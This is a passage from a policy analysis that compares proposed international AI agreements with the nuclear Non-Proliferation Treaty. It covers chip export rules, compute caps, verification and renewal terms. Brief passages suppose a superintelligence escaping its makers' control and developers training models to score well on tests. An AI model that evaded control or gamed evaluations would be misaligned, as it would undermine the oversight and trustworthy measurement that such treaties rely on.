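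States are therefore already unequal in practice, and any AI agreement would start from that inequality. The NPT turned a similar head start into a permanent legal status. An AI agreement could do the same, but it doesn't have to.

### American rules that rank countries

The Biden administration issued the most explicit ranking of countries in January 2025, just before it left office. Its "AI diffusion rule" covered sales of the most powerful AI chips and storage of advanced model weights in every country. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes three groups. A few close allies faced almost no restrictions. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, already could not buy the chips. Most countries were in between, and the rule capped how many chips many of them could buy.

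The middle group included India and Brazil, as well as Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, even though those three belong to NATO. Turkel objected in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* that export controls should constrain adversaries, not allies. If Britain and Brazil had swapped places, the caps would have applied to British companies and not Brazilian ones.

The United States made this ranking without other countries' agreement. The NPT's non-nuclear members at least signed the treaty, in exchange for promises of civil technology and disarmament talks. The middle group in 2025 got a limited supply of chips, and the United States alone set the limit.

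The rule never took full effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies. It formally repealed most of the rule only on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The repeal document also introduced a new ranking.

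#### The November 2026 rule

The new rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot import. The Commerce Department issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter anywhere in the world now needs an American licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

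"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as one, so operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting work between sites. The restriction also applies if a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer years after buying its chips. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

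This may matter a great deal to Chinese developers. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because somebody there might divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, provided the exporter reports the sale. If an American company and a Brazilian company built identical data centres in São Paulo, only the Brazilian one would have to wait for a licence from Washington to buy its chips.

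A rule about diversion could in principle treat countries equally if it gave the same treatment to any country with the same risk, as the IAEA's inspection method does for non-nuclear-weapon states. But The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the American text for never explaining why Brazil is on the list. It suggests the most likely reason is a project under construction at the port of Pecém, apparently a data centre for TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company. If so, a single project has put the whole country in a lower class. Brazil cannot easily get off the list without knowing why it was put there. Buyers face much the same problem with the Australia Group's unexplained refusals.

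#### What do the lower groups get?

Some American advisers want to offer other countries access to AI rather than the means to build it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, recommended helping other countries get valuable AI applications, partly to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning their own computing power for the most advanced models. It also wanted safeguards on American partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to keep either from overtaking the United States in computing power.

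This resembles the NPT's offer of civil nuclear technology but gives countries less. A country that relies on American AI applications has no equivalent of the Article IV right to develop the technology itself, and its supplier can cut off access.

Other governments already have some reason to worry about this. Shortly before Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that the Trump administration's decision to cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model, had caused "a major panic among non-US thinkers on AI".

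### Chips for Peace: a club that most states could join

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, took the name of his proposal from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech offering to share civil nuclear technology. Members would make three commitments:

- to regulate the most advanced AI developed or used on their territory, to common safety standards;
- to share the benefits, with the states that gain most from AI paying for programmes that help the others;
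- to keep high-risk AI away from non-members, through export controls on chips and cloud computing and better protection of model weights.

The proposal draws loosely on the NPT, but its text would not give any member a privilege like that of the five nuclear-weapon states. Any member could build advanced AI if it met the standards. Rich members would have greater obligations than poor ones, but these would depend on how much they gained from AI, and Brazil would take them on if it became a leading developer. The legal division would be between members and non-members, and a non-member could end its exclusion by joining. This is closer to the CWC, which restricts trade with non-members.

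In practice, the club's members could still divide into two tiers. O'Keefe suggests subsidised access to AI models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training for local experts, and cash. Most of this would help countries use AI that others had built. He also warns against giving away chips or model weights that a state could keep after breaking its promises. The safest benefits to share are therefore those the givers can switch off, which would leave recipients dependent on the givers. O'Keefe says that benefits must be both "empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection", but he does not have a design that achieves both.

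Members would negotiate the standards and an international organisation would issue them, but each government would write its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect, members would review each other, and influential states such as the United States would use intelligence and diplomacy to catch lapses. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and would then lose access to advanced chips and software.

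O'Keefe wants procedures to restrain the more powerful members, and wants poorer states to take the lead in deciding what benefits they get. Both would make the agreement fairer. But he bases the agreement on the ability of the United States and its allies to deny chips to others, and they would keep that ability even if the other members outvoted them. The chip-making countries would have something close to the nuclear-weapon states' veto over NPT amendments, even though no clause in the treaty would give them one.

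The plan has no end date. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join, so a country willing to follow every rule might still be excluded. He thinks the plan would have to admit China if China built its own chip industry, because the plan would otherwise be much weaker. This concession is sensible, but it would reward the country that had worked hardest to escape the controls.

He also assumed in 2024 that private companies would do most of the advanced development and that governments would regulate them honestly. He admits that governments may be much less willing to restrain their own military projects. If powerful members exempted theirs, the club would have a privileged class after all.

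### Superintelligence Strategy: deterrence at the top, denial below

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, describe a world with no treaty between the leading AI powers. They think that a state making an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, first perhaps by secret cyberattacks and in the extreme by bombing data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy, and argue that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

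Below that level, states would compete by using AI in their economies and armed forces. They would also practise non-proliferation, which here means keeping AI capabilities that could serve as weapons away from "rogue actors".

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) interprets the plan as a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would apply to every state, but states would enforce it by threats that few of them can make. The United States could probably sabotage a dangerous project in Brazil, while Brazil could do little about one in Texas and would have to trust the superpowers to restrain each other.

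This dependence would get worse if developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* points out that deterrence would then depend on threats of missile strikes, which risk nuclear war. Relying on such threats would also leave enforcement to states that can strike a superpower and survive the response. These are mostly states with nuclear weapons, so the NPT's division would largely determine who could police AI.

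Whether the non-proliferation part of the strategy divides states depends on who counts as a rogue actor. If the term means terrorists and criminals, it doesn't divide them, since every government also tries to keep nerve gas from terrorists. If it includes governments such as Iran's or North Korea's, the countries with the technology would decide which governments count. None of the strategy's three parts, which are deterrence, non-proliferation and competitiveness, obliges those countries to share benefits with the states they deny the technology to, or sets a date or condition for ending the arrangement.

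### One limit for everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, has drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The agreement is meant to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes the first article of a treaty text that would ban artificial superintelligence. Each party "shall not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence" by any means, and must prevent others from doing so on its territory. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, the parties must also prohibit work that materially advances towards it. These obligations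 are the same for every party, so the treaty as written is an equal ban like the CWC.

When governments banned chemical weapons through the CWC, the possessors had stocks to destroy. Nobody is known to have built superintelligence, so the leading states would instead be giving up a future advantage. Unlike the CWC, the article also requires members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent states that have not joined from developing superintelligence. Those states would therefore come under pressure to follow a rule they had not accepted, although members would have to follow it too.

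A rule that applies equally to all states could still preserve a head start. Suppose a treaty limits all new training to a tenth of the computing power that went into today's best models, but lets states keep the models they have. American and Chinese companies could keep using theirs, but no company in Brazil or Nigeria could lawfully train one as good by the same methods. The date of the treaty would work rather like the NPT's cut-off of January 1967. To avoid this, the treaty would have to require the owners to delete their best models or let other members use them.

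The numerical limits therefore matter as much as the principle. MIRI calls its thresholds "guesses" and expects experts to revise them. It also suggests leaving them out of the agreement, as the NPT left the details of inspections to the IAEA and each country. That would let members adjust the limits as the technology changes. But whoever set the limits would decide how much of the leaders' advantage survived, so the voting rules would be important to the other states.

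MIRI's title refers to the "premature" creation of superintelligence, which implies that the ban might one day end. If it did, members would need to agree on who could build superintelligence first. If only one country or group got permission, an equal ban could turn into a two-tier arrangement.

The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, and it borrows principles from both the NPT and the CWC. An AI proposal "modelled on the NPT" therefore would not necessarily divide states into haves and have-nots, since it could copy the treaty's inspections without copying its two classes of states.

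Critics also question whether a ban is necessary. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* splits the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, into separate claims. It finds that the book argues much less fully for two of the claims it needs: that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that governments must adopt one now. An unequal treaty would have to answer this objection too.

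### The Manchester Compact and the US-China talks

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI then. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). He is also putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

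*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay "out of the hands of bad actors".

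The compact would regulate how developers behave, wherever they are, without ranking countries or limiting how powerful an AI system anyone may build. On its published terms, it therefore belongs with the equal agreements, though it is far weaker than a ban. Most of the work would fall on the few countries with leading AI companies. The phrase about bad actors could still divide states later if governments used it to justify denying technology to some of them.

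Who writes the details also matters. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that cannot test models themselves. But most governments have no seat of their own in the G20, so they may receive finished standards, much as most received the NPT from the committee in Geneva.

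The US-China talks have produced even less to classify. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

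As described, these principles would bind both countries equally and no one else. To create a two-tier agreement, the two would also have to decide what other states may build. They have not announced any such plan, although the NPT also grew out of a private understanding between two superpowers. Their own relationship is unequal in one respect, because the American rule against renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day the presidents met.

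### The designs side by side

| Rule or proposal | Who may build advanced AI, or buy the chips for it | Who decides | What other states get | When the division would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US diffusion rule, January 2025 | Close allies almost freely; a large middle group with limits; no American chips for China or Russia | The US government | A limited supply of chips | It ended when Washington withdrew the rule |
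| US rule, November 2026 | In five listed countries, American companies without a licence and others with one; large-scale rental to Chinese companies only with a licence | The US government | Chips, if Washington approves | When Washington changes the rule |
| Chips for Peace | Any member that meets the safety standards | Members negotiate; the chip-making countries can cut others off | For members, access to AI, training or money | For each state, when it joins |
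| Superintelligence Strategy | Nobody may seek dominance; states compete below that level | States that can sabotage their rivals | No promise of shared benefits | No date or condition |
| MIRI's draft | Nobody may build superintelligence | The parties, who would still have to settle the thresholds | The same restraint from every other member | No division in the text |
| Manchester Compact | Anyone, with common safeguards | G20 governments, if they agree | Outside checks on developers, and British testing expertise | No division in the published terms |

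### What do the excluded governments say?

Brazil has the most recent grievance. The day after the American chip rule became public, President Lula's government was assessing its effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, explains that the rule lets Washington approve or refuse sales by its own security criteria, but is not an embargo. It could affect a supercomputer the federal government plans to buy, as well as private data centres that Brazil has been encouraging through its Redata programme. Brazil can cite the NPT's text against demands for wider inspections, but it has no agreement with the United States to cite against the chip rule.

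India has so far asked for common rules. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a "global compact on AI", based on human oversight, safety by design, transparency and strict limits on the use of AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism (Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*). He also said that technology should be global and open-source, not national and exclusive. The proposed compact is close to Britain's guardrails, but the call for open-source technology would conflict with any agreement that keeps the weights of powerful models secret, even one that applied to every country.

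China has objected to exclusion more directly. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 declared that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China has an obvious interest in making this argument because it is the main target of American chip controls. It is also one of the two countries most likely to be in the upper tier of any unequal agreement, and it has not yet had to choose between that position and its stated support for equality.

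Developing countries have mostly complained about limited access to technology. In September 2023 the Group of 77, their main bloc at the UN, met in Havana with China and rejected "technological monopolies" that hold back their development. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, that called for helping developing countries build their AI capacity.

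These governments are asking for the technology rather than asking that nobody have it. An equal ban on superintelligence would remove the insult of a lower legal status but would not give Nigeria any chips. Chips for Peace might give it substantial computing power while leaving the decisive technology with a few members. A government that cares most about development could reasonably prefer Chips for Peace, even though it is less equal.

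Some states have sought a better place in the American system instead of equal rules. In January 2026 Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework on AI within 48 hours of each other, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). India made a similar choice in 2008 when it accepted its nuclear trade exception.

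## What does the treaty record imply for such AI agreements?

The strongest states accepted the same ban as everyone else only on weapons they could do without. If that holds for AI, the United States and China will accept equal limits only on capabilities they don't much want. Whether any such capabilities exist depends on which part of AI a treaty covers.

### Which AI capabilities could the great powers give up?

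*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with earlier arms control and argues that AI is harder to control, because nuclear weapons have only military value, whereas AI strengthens both armies and economies. This leaves little hope for an equal ban on AI in general. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had already called broad bans unlikely to succeed because AI has so many uses. Bans on particular capabilities are still possible.

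Weapons that choose and attack targets on their own are a poor candidate for an agreement, because armies already want them. At a November 2026 meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, Brazil, Austria, Ireland and four other countries proposed negotiating rules on them. The members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and campaigners blamed Russia and the United States. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report.

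The military-utility explanation predicts this result, which resembles the Nixon administration's decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons but defend the tear gas it was using in Vietnam. The result doesn't clearly support the explanation, though, because the convention works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement whatever the others think of the weapons. Supporters of binding rules could adopt a treaty elsewhere by majority vote, but the states that have the weapons would probably stay out, as nuclear-armed states have stayed out of the nuclear weapons ban.

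An equal ban looks much easier for AI that helps people make biological weapons, because the great powers have already renounced those weapons and a terrorist with help from a capable AI threatens all of them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) mentions biological weapons development as one forbidden use that monitors could look for on AI chips. The ban would face the same difficulty as the BWC, since a model that is good at designing vaccines may also be good at designing pathogens. It would therefore also have to depend on purpose.

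#### AI that its makers might not control

Unlike nerve gas, which mainly endangers the people it is aimed at, a superintelligence might escape control and endanger the state that built it too. Building one may therefore do a state more harm than good.

Suppose a government expects an advantage worth 1 if a new AI system stays under control and a loss of 10 if it doesn't. Building it makes sense only if the chance of losing control is below one in eleven, or about 9%. An adviser who puts the chance at 5% will recommend building it, and one who puts it at 20% will want a ban. Nobody can measure the chance well enough to settle the disagreement. In 1969, by contrast, the NSC staff could point to concrete defects of germ weapons.

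The calculation also assumes that nobody else will build the system. If a rival builds it, the first government bears much of the danger anyway and may decide to build it too for the advantage. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, therefore argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, also points out that a state that broke a treaty and built superintelligence would gain a tremendous advantage if the system turned out to share human values. A government that came to believe it had solved the control problem would be in the position of the Soviet Union in 1972, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention while still wanting the weapons it banned.

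MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, partly addresses this. The conditions for lifting its limits might include an established consensus that methods of keeping superintelligence under control work. The ban would then end at about the time the technology became worth having. But governments won't all be convinced at the same time that the methods work, and the most optimistic one will be tempted to leave the agreement first.

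An equal ban on uncontrollable AI is therefore possible in a way that an equal ban on military drones is not, but it requires leaders in both Washington and Beijing to believe in the danger. Fear alone may not be enough. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) notes that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what nuclear weapons do, and that fear of nuclear war was a main reason for the NPT. Yet the NPT still divided states into two classes, because nuclear weapons remained useful to the states that had them.

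### What could the leading states offer?

The NPT's non-nuclear members accepted a treaty that requires disarmament negotiations but sets no deadline for them, and since 1995 they have had no renewal vote to bargain with. A state thinking about staying out of advanced AI could ask whether it would notice if the leading states broke their side of the agreement, and what consequences those states would face.

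| Offer | How others would notice a breach | What a breach would cost the leading state |
|---|---|---|
| Shared benefits | At once, when access or money stops | Little, unless the others' duties lapse too |
| Dated limits on itself | Through inspectors who count chips and watch data centres | Rivals would drop their own limits |
| A vote on renewal | At once, if it ignores the result | The others would be free to build, if they could get chips |
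| Equal inspection | At once, when it turns inspectors away | Suspicion, and probably its own access to rivals' sites |
| No use of AI against states that abstain | Often late or never | Little, if it can deny responsibility |

#### Shared benefits

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI technology could attract states that are not at the forefront of AI to join an agreement. Members could add pressure by restricting trade in AI products with states that do not meet the standards. As with O'Keefe's plan, however, the recipients would depend on suppliers who could withdraw the technology.

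In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a possible solution, which is to attach tamper-resistant processors to AI chips so that a chip could prove how it was being used or block forbidden uses. A leading state could then give other states a copy of a model to run in private, without being able to take it back. Those states could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards.

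This would be a better offer than access over the internet if rival governments could agree on a processor they all trusted. Nobody could take the copy back, but it would still go out of date. Recipients would depend on the supplier for the next model, so the supplier could break the bargain by not sharing it.

#### Dated limits

An AI agreement in which the leading states promised to limit themselves by a fixed date would avoid the largest gap in the NPT. The CWC set such dates, and inspectors could report how many tonnes of nerve agent remained, but they could not do the same for AI models. Barnett explains that even if every copy of a model had been deleted, other states might be unable to verify it. The weights of the top openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A treaty therefore could not rely on deletion to remove the leading states' head start.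 Letting other members use the models is more realistic.

Chips are easier to check than models because only a few factories and data centres matter. As a last resort, inspectors could check that chips had no power. Aarne and Petrie think that tracking the chip supply chain would be enough to police a cap on total data-centre computing power, without any special processors. A cap that tightened on fixed dates is probably the closest AI could come to the chemical ban's timetable.

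The penalty for exceeding the limit would come mainly from the other leading states. Manheim wants governments to agree publicly that any punishment will outweigh the advantage gained. That might deter a government from training more models than the limit allows, but not a government that expects its new system to put it beyond punishment. Aarne and Petrie consider letting each bloc of states disable much of the other blocs' AI computing power, which would make the penalty quick. Brazil would benefit directly only if its own bloc had this ability.

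#### A vote on renewal

Few AI proposals say how a limit would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the exit terms of earlier treaties and recommends a five-year cap on the computing power used in training, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. Any member could leave on four months' notice, citing extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about that long.

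Finke admits that a fixed term has drawbacks. Companies that expected the cap to lapse would spend its last years preparing to expand, and they would know exactly when to lobby.

A renewal vote would give lower-tier states much less leverage in an AI treaty than it gave non-nuclear states in the NPT, unless chips were available from more than one bloc. If the NPT had ended in 1995, countries such as Germany and Japan would have been free to build bombs, which the nuclear powers did not want. If an AI treaty ended, Brazil would be free to build advanced AI, but it would still have to buy the chips from companies in upper-tier states. The leading states would also be free of any limits they had accepted, which they might welcome.

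*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that a broad AI agreement might reserve permanent seats or extra decision-making power for the leading AI nations. If those nations could renew the treaty by themselves, the other members would lose even the leverage of withholding their votes.

#### Equal inspection

Equal inspection has the best prospects, because the leading states need it themselves. The NPT's inspectors were meant to stop new countries from getting the bomb, so the five nuclear states could exempt themselves without defeating the purpose. An AI agreement would mainly be about what American and Chinese developers were doing, and each government would want to check the other. Once both had let inspectors in, applying the same rules to everyone would add little to their burden.

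*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development and release of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Military data centres are the likely obstacle to agreement. Barnett warns that states may be unwilling to include the chips there. If the United States and China exempted their military sites and other states could not, inspections would be unequal, as they are under the NPT.

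#### Promises not to use AI against others

A promise not to use AI against states that give it up would be the counterpart of a negative security assurance. Aarne and Petrie call something similar a "sovereignty guarantee". In one version, a leading state would promise not to develop technology that undermines other countries' nuclear deterrents. This would protect only nuclear-armed states and their allies, so the AI agreement would repeat the NPT's division. A broader version would forbid all powerful new non-nuclear offensive weapons.

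Both would be very hard to check. Aarne and Petrie think that ruling out unforeseen weapons would eventually require monitoring a country's whole research system. A breach could also be much harder to see than a nuclear explosion. A government might take months to trace a cyberattack and might never prove who was behind it. The attacker would then escape most of the outrage that helps deter nuclear use, and the promise, like the Budapest Memorandum, would add little to whatever restraint already existed.

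A state that accepted such a promise and let others race ahead might be far behind by the time it needed to object. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect weaker states to push early for limits on the leaders' capabilities, while they still have bargaining power. The non-nuclear states' experience after 1995 supports this approach.

### Where does the nuclear comparison break down?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are as different as critics often say, since finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That seems right, and some of the differences are directly relevant to a two-tier treaty.

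AI has far more civilian value than nuclear technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) notes that nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons lost little income and could keep their reactors. Giving up advanced AI might mean losing a good deal, so a country asked to do so would have reason to demand much more in return than non-nuclear states got under the NPT.

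Critics add that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* replies that governments had to negotiate that line too, and that most proliferation crises were disputes about where it was. The dispute over Iran's enrichment programme is one example. But nuclear negotiators could at least argue about how many kilograms of uranium a country had and how far it had enriched them, whereas AI has no equally good measure of danger.

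The developers are also private companies. In the 1960s Washington and Moscow were bargaining over their own armed forces' weapons, but governments today would limit firms with investors and customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. The CWC shows that private industry can operate under international inspection. But chemical companies did not depend on nerve gas for their income, whereas leading AI companies sell the technology that a treaty would limit.

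#### No test explosion

The NPT could sort states into two classes because a nuclear explosion is a public event with a date. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that other countries can detect one from far away with seismic sensors. AI, however, improves gradually, and a company can keep its best model secret. AI Frontiers argues that even the oldest bomb changes a country's position in the world, while an old AI model mostly doesn't.

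Negotiators would need a substitute. They might admit to the upper tier any state whose companies had trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power by a set date, but outsiders often don't know how much a developer used. Test scores would also be unreliable, because compancould train a model to do well on the test. Governments could instead rely on declarations, as the abandoned chemical stockpile plan did, but that would reward exaggeration. A future cutoff date would also start a rush. Barnett warns that states might stockpile chips if they expect a prohibition. The NPT avoided such a rush by using a date that had already passed.

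AI Frontiers allows one exception: superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage and so divide states as sharply as nuclear weapons did. A treaty based on that division would probably come too late, because the creator would by then have little reason to bargain.

### How quickly would a fixed limit lose its force?

Inspectors can still judge danger by the quantity of plutonium, because the physics of a plutonium bomb has not changed since 1968. But the computing power needed to train an AI model of a given capability keeps falling as developers find better methods and data. A limit on computing power that works when governments sign it can therefore become useless even if nobody breaks it.

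Suppose that at the start of 2027 a dangerous model takes 100 units of computing power to train, and governments forbid training runs of more than 10 units. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, the model would take about 17 units after one year, fewer than 3 after two and less than half a unit after three. Developers could train it without breaking the limit after about fifteen months, and by the end of the third year the limit would be more than twenty times what they needed.

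Other estimates of the rate vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on subjective weights for different levels of capability.

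| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Units needed after three years | When the 10-unit limit stops working |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12.5 | After about 3 years and 4 months |
| 3-fold | 3.7 | After about 2 years and 1 month |
| 6-fold | 0.46 | After about 15 months |
| 10-fold | 0.1 | After 12 months |
| 60-fold | 0.0005 | After about 7 months |

The limit lasts three years only at the slowest rate. Chips also get cheaper, by about 1.3-fold a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. At that rate, combined with the sixfold rate, a training run that cost $1 billion in 2027 would cost about $2 million in 2030. Governments, large companies and some criminal groups could afford that.

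These are the costs of training a model, which people often confuse with the price of using one. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). It falls faster than the cost of training, partly because developers can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. Applying those figures to a limit on training would make the limit seem to fail much sooner than it would. They are relevant to how many people could run a dangerous model once it existed. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

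The example may still be too pessimistic for small, secret projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that better methods have helped large training runs far more than small ones. At a very small scale, it estimates gains of perhaps 20-fold over ten years, less than chips improved in that time. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress comes from better data, some of which other AI models generate. If a treaty stopped developers from building stronger models, part of that supply might end.

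Governments could respond by lowering the limit as methods improve. Barnett considers this necessary, but each reduction would take computing power away from harmless uses and bring smaller data centres under inspection. MIRI's draft would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for that research, so inspectors might be able to keep track of them. Interviewing researchers would work much less well once AI systems did the research.

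As costs fall, an equal cap fails for all its members at about the same time, while a two-tier agreement first fails to keep the lower tier from getting what the upper tier already has. To prevent that, the leading states would have to tighten the rules on everyone else every year or two while moving ahead themselves. Non-nuclear states resented being asked to accept one Additional Protocol, and lower-tier states in an AI agreement would face similar requests repeatedly.

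### Would two tiers be faster and easier to check?

If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, governments can't spend 25 years on a treaty, as they did on chemical weapons. A two-tier agreement could start with two or three governments. Asterisk's *The puzzle of non-proliferation* describes the superpowers as tacit partners in the NPT, which took only about three years of serious negotiation. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also says arms control is likely to work better when it needs fewer states.

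The leaders could also enforce their terms immediately, because few countries make advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" in which members would not export large quantities of the best chips to states that failed international inspections. It would build on existing export controls.

An unequal treaty might reduce the rewards for cheating. A state that secretly built a few nuclear weapons might dominate everybody else if no other country had any, but it would gain much less if several countries had hundreds. Similarly, a few permitted AI powers might be able to contain a cheat that nobody could stop under a total ban.

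Speed is a weaker argument for an unequal AI treaty than it looks. The BWC, an equal ban, took only four years. The weapons' remaining value and the dispute over inspections delayed the chemical ban, and the same obstacles would slow an unequal AI treaty.

A two-tier agreement would mainly make diplomacy easier, because fewer governments would have to agree at first. It would not leave many fewer countries to check. Inspectors would still need to make sure that nobody in the lower tier was training forbidden models, and they would also have to monitor the permitted projects, which the NPT largely doesn't require.

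The nuclear record also suggests that rival powers must both be in the upper tier of an unequal treaty. Hatz describes the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. By the estimate Finke uses, American AI models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so China has no reason to accept a lower tier. An agreement with both countries in the upper tier is more plausible, but Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the two countries yet share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

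AI Frontiers rejects the nuclear model. It argues that an export cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get, and that no AI ingredient is as scarce as plutonium. Smugglers already move advanced chips into China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. AI Frontiers prefers standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. These would suit most commercial AI but could not stop a government determined to build superintelligence.

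Whether an AI agreement should have one tier or two depends most on which danger it is meant to prevent. If the danger is misuse by terrorists or reckless governments, fewer possessors may mean less risk, as with nuclear weapons. But a system that nobody can control would be about as dangerous whether it escaped from a laboratory in Texas or in São Paulo. Under a two-tier agreement, Brazil would give up advanced AI without becoming any safer from the projects most likely to go wrong. Such an agreement offers very little protection against loss of control unless the upper tier also accepts a strict limit.

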